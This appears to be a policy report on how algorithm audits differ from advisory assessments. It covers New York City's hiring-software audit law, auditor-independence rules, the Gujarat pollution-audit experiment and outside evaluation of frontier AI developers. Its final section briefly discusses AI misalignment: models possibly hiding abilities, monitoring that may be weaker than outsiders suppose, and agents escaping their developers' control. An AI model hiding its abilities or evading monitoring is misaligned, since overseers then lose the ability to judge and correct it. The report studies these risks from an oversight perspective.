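Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.73 ratio. It sets no minimum ratio, does not require a significance test, and does not make the employer fix the program or stop using it. The employer complies by having the audit done and posting the summary. Other discrimination laws still apply, but different agencies enforce them.

Lam and colleagues wrote more demanding criteria for audits under this law, drawing partly on their experience as assessors. The criteria cover the company's governance and risk assessment as well as its statistics. Because the ratio is below 0.80, the company would have to justify why women are at a disadvantage. It would also have to show how uncertain the ratio is (a standard 95% interval here runs from about 0.51 to 1.06) and test for significance, using a z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's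 exact test for smaller ones.

The auditor would also ask why "selected" is the right outcome to measure, since a program might affect invitations to interview differently from job offers. On governance, the company would have to show that someone who can influence changes to the product is responsible for the risk of bias.

A company could meet all of these criteria with a ratio of 0.73, so even a pass under this stricter scheme would not mean the program had met the four-fifths guideline. The result also depends largely on which justifications the auditor accepts. "Fewer of the women held the licence the job requires" is a better reason than "the program prefers people without career breaks", but the criterion doesn't define what counts as sufficient, so two auditors could judge the same reason differently.

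An assessor would investigate the 0.73 ratio whether or not it was statistically significant. The assessor could look at which features of the applications put women at a disadvantage, check whether the rejected women were qualified, gather more data, and find out how recruiters treated women before the firm bought the program. If career breaks were the cause, the assessor could recommend removing that feature and help test the new version. The assessor should warn the client against just selecting three more women, which would bring the ratio up to the guideline without fixing the cause.

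### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) studied how employers responded in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes.

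Only 18 of the employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The sample consisted largely of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

About 95% of employers had no report, but a missing report does not prove a violation. An employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its software doesn't "substantially assist" its decisions. Two employers can use the same program and reach different answers, because the answer depends on how much weight their recruiters give it, which outsiders cannot check. Nobody can therefore calculate how many employers are violating the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23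 said that the law did not apply to them.

Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. Wright and colleagues doubt that hiring software is really that even-handed. Several auditors told their research partners that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the study began. An employer with a bad result had a reason to withhold it, because a published ratio of 0.73 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. By the researchers' calculation, the city's fines could total at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more.

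### What auditors experienced

The research partners were Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors approved of the law's aims but did not think it was a very effective way of auditing. Many blamed the law's phrase "substantially assist". Vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition, and civil society groups had warned that a narrower one would let employers exempt themselves.

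The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor does. Some prepared companies for an audit, some performed the audit, some advised on how to fix the problems it revealed, and some certified that other people's audits were sound. A few refused to call themselves auditors because they believed auditors must not give advice. Others saw no conflict in offering both audits and advice, and some found the advice more profitable.

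The arithmetic was easy compared with getting the data. The law binds the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records, and some vendors refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Some employers had never recorded applicants' race or gender, and one of them argued that its software therefore couldn't be biased. Another had no data on gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women because half of the population is. City rules forbid employers to infer such data, but auditors said that it still happened, often from people's names. (Lam and colleagues understood from city officials that inference might be acceptable in artificial test data, and wrote criteria for that case.)

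Even complete data can mislead if someone chooses which part to use. The city's guidance said almost nothing about sampling, and one auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". Nobody in the study admitted to doing this. But a reader who sees only the final ratios could not tell whether it had happened, so an auditor has good reason to verify how the company assembled its data.

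Some interviewees saw benefits. One said the audit had given a client's staff a single document about the AI system and a shared language for discussing it. Wright and colleagues heard from an employer that had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Neither study could establish whether employers discriminated less as a result.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later compiled a larger collection, gathering every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and software vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool for one position. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports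 from 2023.

In this collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other study's nine ratios in 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. A single audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53%. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance. The law makes the most successful group the benchmark, and when there are many small groups, one may come out on top by chance. An auditor similarly told Groves and colleagues that the test loses its statistical validity when the data determine which groups to compare.

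Missing data mean that the true ratio could be higher or lower than the calculated one. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change each ratio by assuming that all of these applicants belonged to one group and that the program had selected either all or none of them. Suppose that the invented program had also screened 50 people who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 33/200 (16.5%) to 83/200 (41.5%), and the ratio from 0.55 to 1.38.

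On that deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios for which the researchers could do the calculation might really be below 0.80. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure would be 28%.

The law allows an audit to use artificial "test data" instead of real applicants' records if an employer has too few, and 16% of the reports did so. In some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results did not measure how the program treats people. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several users of the same program. Several employers that used HireVue's software published results that appeared to come from the same analysis, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report.

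One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This may reflect which audits employers publish more than the auditor's standards, but it means that a job applicant can learn very little from a pass.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The fullest summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group. The firm performs the audits the law requires, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

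The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tried to make some through the city's public hotline, but 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department received very few complaints but had not looked into why.

The department had also checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the publication of results. The department denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. The comparison suggests that the department missed problems in the easiest cases, where companies had published an audit, but it does not cover employers that published none.

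Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to start its own investigations. The Comptroller concluded that the department did have that power but rarely used it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more carefully and consult the city's technology office, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The main weakness therefore remains, because applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

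WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients from November, describes more aggressive enforcement by the department under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money and staff. The warning concerns the department's work in general, so it is weak evidence about hiring software. In October the City Council held an oversight hearing on AI, which the city called the first of its kind in the world (CBS News, 2026). Stricter enforcement could produce more published audits, but it would not by itself change what they measure.

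### What a narrow criterion leaves out

Local Law 144 audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. They don't test whether a program can identify people who would be good at the job. They also don't compare the program with the recruiters it assists or replaces, who might be more biased, so an applicant who sees a poor ratio cannot tell whether a human would be fairer.

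Comparing scores to the median can also miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose that a program scores 100 men and 100 women, and that 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which means that men and women score above the median at the same rate. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men and five are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. An audit could comply with the law without mentioning this disparity.

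Another gap is how recruiters use the program. In the earlier invented example, recruiters never read the second page of a ranked list. Lam and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an auditor reading the company's risk assessment learns that candidates on the first page get most of the interviews. That auditor should tell the colleague checking the statistics, who can then ask whether the company measured the right outcome. This is better than checking the ratio alone, but it works only if the company has already noticed the problem and written it down.

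The main argument for a narrow criterion is that it makes results comparable. If every auditor calculates the same ratio in the same way, applicants and regulators can compare employers, and researchers can follow changes over time. Open-ended reports don't allow these comparisons because each examines something different. Lam and colleagues add that if a requirement is too broad, companies pass too easily and nothing changes.

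New York's experience supports this argument less than one might expect. The law's formula always uses the most successful group as the benchmark, so no ratio can be higher than 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the benchmark. Audits also differ in their use of random test data and pooled records, and in how they treat applicants whose demographic group is unknown, so two ratios of 0.85 may be barely comparable.

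The problem may be the loose rules around the ratio, though, rather than narrowness itself. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard machine-readable format, fuller disclosure of where the data came from and published guidelines for the auditor's conclusion. These changes would make the ratios much easier to compare. They also want audits to cover more groups and to measure gaps at the cut-offs employers actually use. A law could require all of this and still be precise enough to audit, though each addition would make the audit more expensive and give auditors more to disagree about.

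## Independence rules and the evidence on whether they work

Precise criteria don't help if the auditor has a reason to misreport whether a system meets them. Accounting researchers commonly define audit quality as the probability that the auditor will discover a serious error and report it. *The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) links discovery to the auditor's competence and reporting to independence. Rules that stop advisers from auditing protect independence but can reduce competence, because the adviser is often the outsider who knows the system best.

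### Four threats to an auditor's judgement

The first threat is self-review. Suppose a consultant tells a firm to remove career breaks from the data its hiring program uses, and helps retrain the program. If the same consultant later audits the program and finds that it still puts women at a disadvantage, reporting this means admitting that their own remedy failed. Even an honest consultant may look for a kinder explanation. An assessor who returns to check their own remedy has the same bias, but the client knows who recommended the remedy, suffers if it fails, and can get a second opinion. A job applicant reading an audit summary usually doesn't know who recommended the remedy and can't get a second opinion.

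Auditors also depend on fees. In a 1981 model, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo explained why this can matter even when the fee looks modest. Suppose that a first audit costs the auditor $50,000, and each later one costs $30,000 because the auditor already knows the company. Competition holds the price at $35,000 a year. The auditor loses $15,000 in the first year and needs three more years to earn it back, so it would lose money if the company carried out a threat to leave after one year. Advisory work gives the auditor even more to lose. A company can also disguise a bribe for a favourable opinion as a consulting fee.

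Assessors depend on fees too, but a client that pays for an overly favorable assessment mostly misleads itself. There are exceptions, such as a product manager who commissions an assessment to reassure the board. Assessors may even be tempted to exaggerate, because the more problems they find, the more work they can sell.

Familiarity is harder to regulate than financial ties. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. They also cite a study in which credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with the companies they rated. In a second-party assessment, familiarity is mostly an advantage. For example, recruiters are more likely to tell an assessor they know and trust that they never read the second page of a ranking.

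The last threat is opinion shopping, in which the auditee looks for an auditor who will give a favourable opinion. It can corrupt a whole market even if most auditors want to be honest, because the lenient ones get the work. Raji and colleagues point to vehicle inspections, where car owners who can choose their inspectors tend to pick lenient ones and avoid testing stations that have failed them. A client can also shop for a lenient assessor, but it then gets poor advice, and outsiders are not supposed to rely on the result.

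An assessment loses much of this protection if the client publishes it or shows it to customers. Its readers are then in the same position as the readers of an audit, except that usually no rules governed who could do the work.

### What the rules prohibit

Lawmakers and standards bodies have written four sets of rules that draw the line between advising and auditing in different places. People who design algorithm audits often borrow from the last two, although these were not written for algorithms.

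| | Advice before the audit | Advice during or after the audit | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU Digital Services Act, Article 37** | No related non-audit services in the previous 12 months | None for 12 months after the audit | No more than 10 consecutive years; no fee that depends on the result |
| **New York City, Local Law 144** | Permanent bar on anyone involved in using, developing or distributing the tool; no general waiting period | No employment relationship during the audit; no rule for afterwards | No direct or material indirect financial interest during the audit |
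| **ISO/IEC 17021-1** | Two years after internal audits, or after consultancy by a related body | No management system consultancy at all | Two years before a former consultant to the client can join its audit |
| **US Sarbanes-Oxley Act** | No general waiting period for services | Nine prohibited categories while the firm is the auditor | The lead partner must change after five years |

The Digital Services Act, part of which Prighter reproduces online as *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an audit at least once a year. The Act also restricts the other services that auditors can provide to the companies they audit, but the restriction covers services "related to the matters audited", a phrase that could be read narrowly.

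The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) makes it difficult to read the independence rule narrowly. Its examples of disqualifying services include training, software development and maintenance, content moderation as a subcontractor, and consultancy on governance, performance or internal controls. They also include assessing the platform's compliance for internal purposes, even as a one-off test. A second-party assessment of the matters under audit would therefore disqualify the assessor for a year. Firms that audit the platform's financial accounts remain eligible, which suits the large accounting firms.

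However, Article 37 does not fully separate auditing from advice. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report that explains how it will carry them out or justifies not doing so. The same auditor can return the next year and judge a system that the platform changed on the auditor's recommendation. This is a mild form of self-review, though perhaps a sensible one, since a negative opinion without recommendations would be of little use to a platform trying to comply.

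The platform itself also checks whether the auditor is independent before hiring it, and should review past contracts as part of that check. The audit report must include their agreement, so outsiders have some chance of noticing a conflict of interest.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. It excludes anyone who "is or was involved in using, developing, or distributing" the tool. This exclusion has no time limit, so a consultant who helped build a hiring tool can never audit it.

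The other two exclusions apply only during the audit. The auditor may not be employed by the vendor or by an employer that seeks to use the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. A firm could therefore advise an employer on its hiring policies until just before the audit and sell it more advice afterward. An assessor who retrained the program was probably "involved in developing" it, but the rule doesn't make clear whether one who only tested it for bias was.

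ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage something such as quality or security. A certification body may not offer management system consultancy to anyone, including organisations it doesn't certify. If it has carried out internal audits for an organisation, the recognised safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying the system. The same period applies to consultants who want to take part in auditing an organisation they have advised, and when a body related to the certifier gave the advice. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems.

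The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting. It prohibits a firm that audits a public company's accounts from also providing that company with:

- bookkeeping;
- design or implementation of financial information systems;
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions;
- actuarial services;
- outsourced internal audit;
- management functions or human resources services;
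- broker, dealer, investment adviser or investment banking services;
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit;
- any other service that the board overseeing auditors prohibits by regulation.

Most of these would make the auditor check its own figures or act as part of the company's management. Tax advice is generally still allowed if the company's audit committee approves it in advance.

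According to Quick and colleagues, EU law bans auditors from selling certain services to the public-interest companies they audit, and caps fees for permitted services at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. An auditor that earned an average of €1 million a year from auditing a bank could therefore sell it at most €700,000 of other services. The cap limits financial dependence, but even a small piece of advice could still create a serious self-review problem.

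Under all of these rules, the auditee still chooses and pays the auditor, which makes opinion shopping possible. The best evidence on what happens when someone else does both comes from factories in India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could cause heavy pollution had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment on this market that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator's help.

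The old system had respectable rules. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten under the Digital Services Act. In practice, auditors received little supervision. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements.

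The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
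- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at plants under the old system, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. About 56% of those readings were within the legal limits. In the auditors' reports for the same plants and pollutants, the share was 29 percentage points higher. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, while the colleges found 19% in that range.

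Under the new system, the gap shrank from 29 points to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system had just attracted more honest firms, and suggests that rules that change auditors' incentives can reduce their bias.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three points, which could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants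 reacted most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment can't show which part of the system worked, because the plants received all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and argue that some would fail alone. A higher fee does little good if the plant can still pay the auditor on the side, and re-checks are a weak deterrent if plants keep choosing auditors known for leniency. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose sharply when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part may have helped, although this comparison over time is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

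Gujarat later adopted part of the package, in 2015 according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, checks on the accuracy of their work. All four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network, so it is not a neutral source on their success.

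Accuracy improved greatly in the experiment even though auditors under both systems had to recommend pollution controls to the plants they audited. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for changing who selects, pays and checks auditors, but it did not test whether auditors should give advice. The rules on algorithm audits in New York and the EU mostly don't change who selects, pays and checks auditors. They do restrict advice, and the evidence on those restrictions has to come from accounting.

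### Do auditors who also advise do worse audits?

An auditor who has advised a company may be reluctant to criticise it, but also knows where to look for errors, so advising could plausibly make audits either worse or better. Suppose an auditor who gives no advice has a 60% chance of finding a serious error and a 90% chance of reporting it once found. The chance that the error is reported is then 0.60 × 0.90 = 54%. If advising raises the chance of finding the error to 70% but lowers the chance of reporting it to 77%, the result is still about 54%. A study that measured only how often auditors reported serious errors would find no effect, even though advising had made the auditor more competent and less independent.

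Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies, published between 1985 and 2022, that used company records and fee data. They found no clear evidence that selling other services makes audits worse. Fourteen of the studies tested whether auditors who earned more from other services were less likely to criticise a company's accounts in their formal audit opinion. Six found a sign of lower quality, six found no significant effect, one found a weak sign of higher quality, and one found mixed results that depended on the service.

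The evidence on perceptions is less favourable to the auditors. Most studies found that people trust an audit less when the auditor also earns fees for other services. Tax advice seems to reduce trust less than other consulting does. An audit is supposed to give outsiders justified confidence, so a loss of trust matters even if the auditor's work is as good as before.

Habib's *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* (2012) pooled the results of earlier studies and found that higher non-audit fees were associated with less reliable accounts. But the correlation was only 0.02, so differences in these fees would account for about 0.04% (0.02 squared) of the variation in the quality of accounts. Habib attributes the low figure to how differently the studies measured quality. When he separated the measures, high fees were associated with more manipulation of reported profits and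 fewer warnings that a company might fail.

Tepalagul and Lin (2015) described the evidence as mixed in a broader review that also considered how long auditors stay with a client and how much they depend on it.

Researchers have disagreed about this, sometimes impolitely. Habib reports that the people who drafted the Sarbanes-Oxley restrictions relied on a study by Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, which linked high non-audit fees to inflated profits. At least three later papers challenged it. The accounting researcher Jere Francis suspected that these rebuttals were published partly because academics had some sympathy for an accounting establishment upset by the study. Researchers also disagree about Enron. Raji and colleagues describe a widespread view that the fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to Andersen's failure, but two researchers whom Habib quotes saw no evidence that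 the consulting fees were to blame.

The weak average effect does not prove that advice is harmless. Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they rely on signs such as critical opinions, which are ambiguous. A clean opinion, for example, may be correct because a consultant helped the company fix its accounts before the audit. Few countries required companies to disclose these fees before the 2000s, so much of the research covers a period when regulators had already banned the services they considered most dangerous. That research is better evidence about the services that remained legal than about what would happen without the bans.

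Future sales may also matter more than past ones. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which financial auditors did worse audits for clients that seemed willing to buy other services from them later. In another, vehicle testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the emissions limits. They also cite an exception, in which the chance to sell more did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for companies facing a takeover. Still, the evidence somewhat supports the EU's ban on related services for 12 months after an audit, which has no counterpart in New York.

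### From pollution and accounts to algorithms

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. The lesson that auditors respond to the people who choose and pay them probably does carry over to algorithms, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to pollution. But the size of the effect could be very different, because nobody in Gujarat thought the old system worked well, which left much room for improvement.

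Re-checks should work well for narrow numerical criteria. Emissions change from day to day, but a second auditor who calculates an impact ratio from the same records should get the same number. The second auditor would need the original records, in case someone had picked favourable rows. Re-checks would be less useful for a criterion such as "the company has adequately justified the disparity", because two honest auditors could disagree, and paying them to agree might only encourage them to give the safest answer.

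Better auditing might also change companies' behaviour less than it did in Gujarat. The regulator there could close plants or cut off their water and electricity, and about a tenth of the plants had lost a utility connection in the year before the experiment. New York has no penalty for a low impact ratio, and more honest audits could lead more employers to publish nothing. The Gujarat reforms didn't solve non-reporting either, since around 30% of plants under both the old and new systems submitted no audit in the first year.

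Random assignment would also be harder for algorithmic systems. Auditors in Gujarat took standard measurements, so one could replace another fairly easily, but someone who can audit hiring software may know little about how a social network recommends videos. A regulator could still choose at random among qualified firms if there were enough of them.

The accounting research is probably too reassuring when applied to algorithms. Financial auditors work under detailed professional standards, can face ruinous liability, and in many countries have a public body inspecting their work. Algorithm auditors have much less to restrain them. An assessor's advice also usually concerns the system an auditor would examine, whereas tax advice, which seems fairly harmless in accounting, may have little to do with most of the accounts. But the knowledge gained from advising may be more valuable in auditing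 algorithms than in auditing accounts. Raji and colleagues note that an auditor could take a long time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform.

### Can one firm do both jobs?

The firm that assesses a system should not also audit it for the same client at the same time. It would be judging its own advice, earning two fees from the company, and working closely with the staff whose evidence it has to question. A separate auditor can still benefit from the assessor's knowledge if the client shares the assessor's report, and would not have to defend that report.

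Assessing systems for some clients and auditing them for others is much less of a problem. An assessor who has studied ten hiring programs will probably be better at auditing an eleventh. The EU and New York rules allow this, and BABL AI sells both kinds of work. The ban in ISO/IEC 17021-1 on offering management system consultancy to anyone seems hard to justify on the evidence about fees alone, although outsiders can easily check compliance with it.

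A firm can end up reviewing its own work even if it had never worked for the audited company before. This happens, for example, when it helps a vendor redesign a hiring program and then audits an employer that uses the program. New York's rule covers this case because it refers to the tool as well as the employer. A firm may also hope to sell advisory services to a company after auditing it, so a limit on later sales is useful.

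A waiting period reduces some threats to independence more than others. After a year or two, the adviser depends less on the client's money, and some of the staff it knew may have left. But if the program it helped to design is still in use, the adviser would still be reviewing its own work. It would make more sense to bar designers from auditing a system for as long as their work remains in it, as New York effectively does, and to use a waiting period for those who gave more general advice.

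The EU rule bars an auditor from related advisory work during an audit and for 12 months before and after it, so a three-month audit rules out such work for 27 months. A firm that audits the same platform every year can never do such work for the platform, because each new audit begins before the 12 months after the last one are over.

The main argument for strict separation is that outsiders, such as a rejected applicant, can't tell whether an adviser who passes a system was honest, and the research on perceptions suggests that many people will assume the adviser wasn't. A flat ban is also easier to enforce than a promise to be objective. A less strict option is to keep both services in one firm but separate them internally. The British regulator told the four largest accounting firms to run their audit practices separately from the rest of their business by June 2024. This may reduce the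 pressure on individual auditors, but the audit practice and the consultants still belong to the same firm.

The argument against strict independence rules is that few people can do this work well, and every prohibition excludes some of them. If only eight firms can competently audit a particular kind of system, and a company has recently taken advice from five of them, it has three left to choose from. Any limit on how long a firm may audit the same company would eventually exclude those three as well. A company could even disqualify an auditor it feared by hiring it for a small piece of advice. Small firms may suffer most. Some of the auditors interviewed about New York's law found advice more profitable than audits, so a firm that had to choose might well give up auditing. Large accounting firms could more easily afford to turn down the advisory work.

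The EU rules partly meet this objection. Several organisations can share an audit, and an auditor can subcontract work to specialists. They can pool their expertise to meet the requirements, but each must be independent. A small firm that understands recommendation algorithms can therefore contribute without being able to audit the whole platform, though it still has to give up advising that platform on the same matters.

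The shortage is also partly due to low fees. When the researchers in Gujarat offered nearly twice the usual fee, more auditors volunteered than the study needed, even though they would face random re-checks. Those auditors were already certified, and higher fees can't quickly produce experts in algorithms. But if audits paid well enough that firms didn't need to sell advice to the companies they audit, the field would lose fewer of its existing experts under strict separation.

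## Outside evaluation of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that build general-purpose AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. Several now let outsiders examine their models and safety practices, and both the developers and the outsiders usually call this third-party work. On the five points of comparison, however, most of it has features of both a second-party assessment and a third-party audit. One reason is that there are no agreed criteria yet for what a developer must do to pass.

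### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for strengthening outside evaluation. It treats an audit as a rigorous kind of third-party assessment. Auditors use deep access to confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and they compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that could carry them out.

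Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define some of the measures and criteria themselves, adjust the scope when new issues emerge, and include recommendations in their reports, much as an assessor does. Hasan and colleagues would probably not call all of this auditing. The flexibility makes sense because a fixed checklist could quickly fall behind the technology, but readers then have to trust the auditor's choice of criteria as well as the findings.

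Audits of this kind could vary enormously in depth, so the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level, or AAL:

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information and less need to rely on the company's statements. It also covers risks across the company as a whole.
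- **AAL-3** leaves fewer assumptions unchecked and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** rules out any significant deception by the company.

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge before its own staff may use it. An AAL-1 auditor could test one model and read the company's account of the rest, but would probably not discover that engineers had used an untested model for weeks. An AAL-2 auditor, with access to internal records and staff, might well discover this unless someone had falsified the records. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that no such hidden model existed, perhaps by accounting for all the computing power the company had used.

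Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They also acknowledge that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 examination an audit, which customers could easily miss when they hear that a developer has "passed an AAL-1 audit".

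Findings about frontier AI can also become misleading within days or weeks, as a company adjusts a model or the software around it, so an annual audit like New York's would be far too slow on its own. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several reports in which the developer Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low. METR is funded by donations and says it accepts free model access and computing credits from AI companies, but no payment for its evaluations. It therefore has less reason than a commercial auditor to fear losing a client, though it could still lose its access to models.

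Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument about misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that serious misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. The report also contains a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model.

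In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that section's argument on METR's behalf in October. Anthropic in effect set the questions by choosing which claims to make. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but did not change its conclusions.

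Their best guess was that, as Anthropic claimed, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

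An auditor who checked only the claim "the risk is low" would have passed it. The reviewers' reasons are more informative than the verdict because they include limited capability, which protects people only until the next large improvement. An open-ended result suits this kind of question better than a yes or no.

The veto is harder to judge. Anthropic didn't block severe criticism, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't know whether a reviewer softens a draft to avoid a veto. They also might not hear about a review that a company blocked.

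METR's earlier reviews mixed checking with something close to advice. In March, METR (2026) published reviews of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and of a revised document that the company had sent it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the automation of research and development, both as it stood and with the changes it expected the company to make. Those changes probably addressed METR's own criticisms, which would make this a mild case of self-review.

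Financial auditors do something similar when they ask a company to correct its draft accounts before they sign. METR also published both versions, so readers can see what changed. Even with this exchange, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

METR has also studied several companies at once, which makes comparison easier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined how far the AI agents they use internally might escape their control. METR also stated whether any redacted information had been important to its conclusions, a disclosure that New York hiring audits do not include.

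### Testing by governments before release

Governments have also tested frontier models, often before public release. The main bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, those three companies agreed to give the US center early versions of their models to evaluate for capabilities and security.

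Taxpayers fund both bodies, so neither depends on the developer for money. Both choose most of their own tests. But they still depend on the developer for early access, and they generally look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards instead of checking compliance with a published standard. They report any problems to the developer, which can then fix them.

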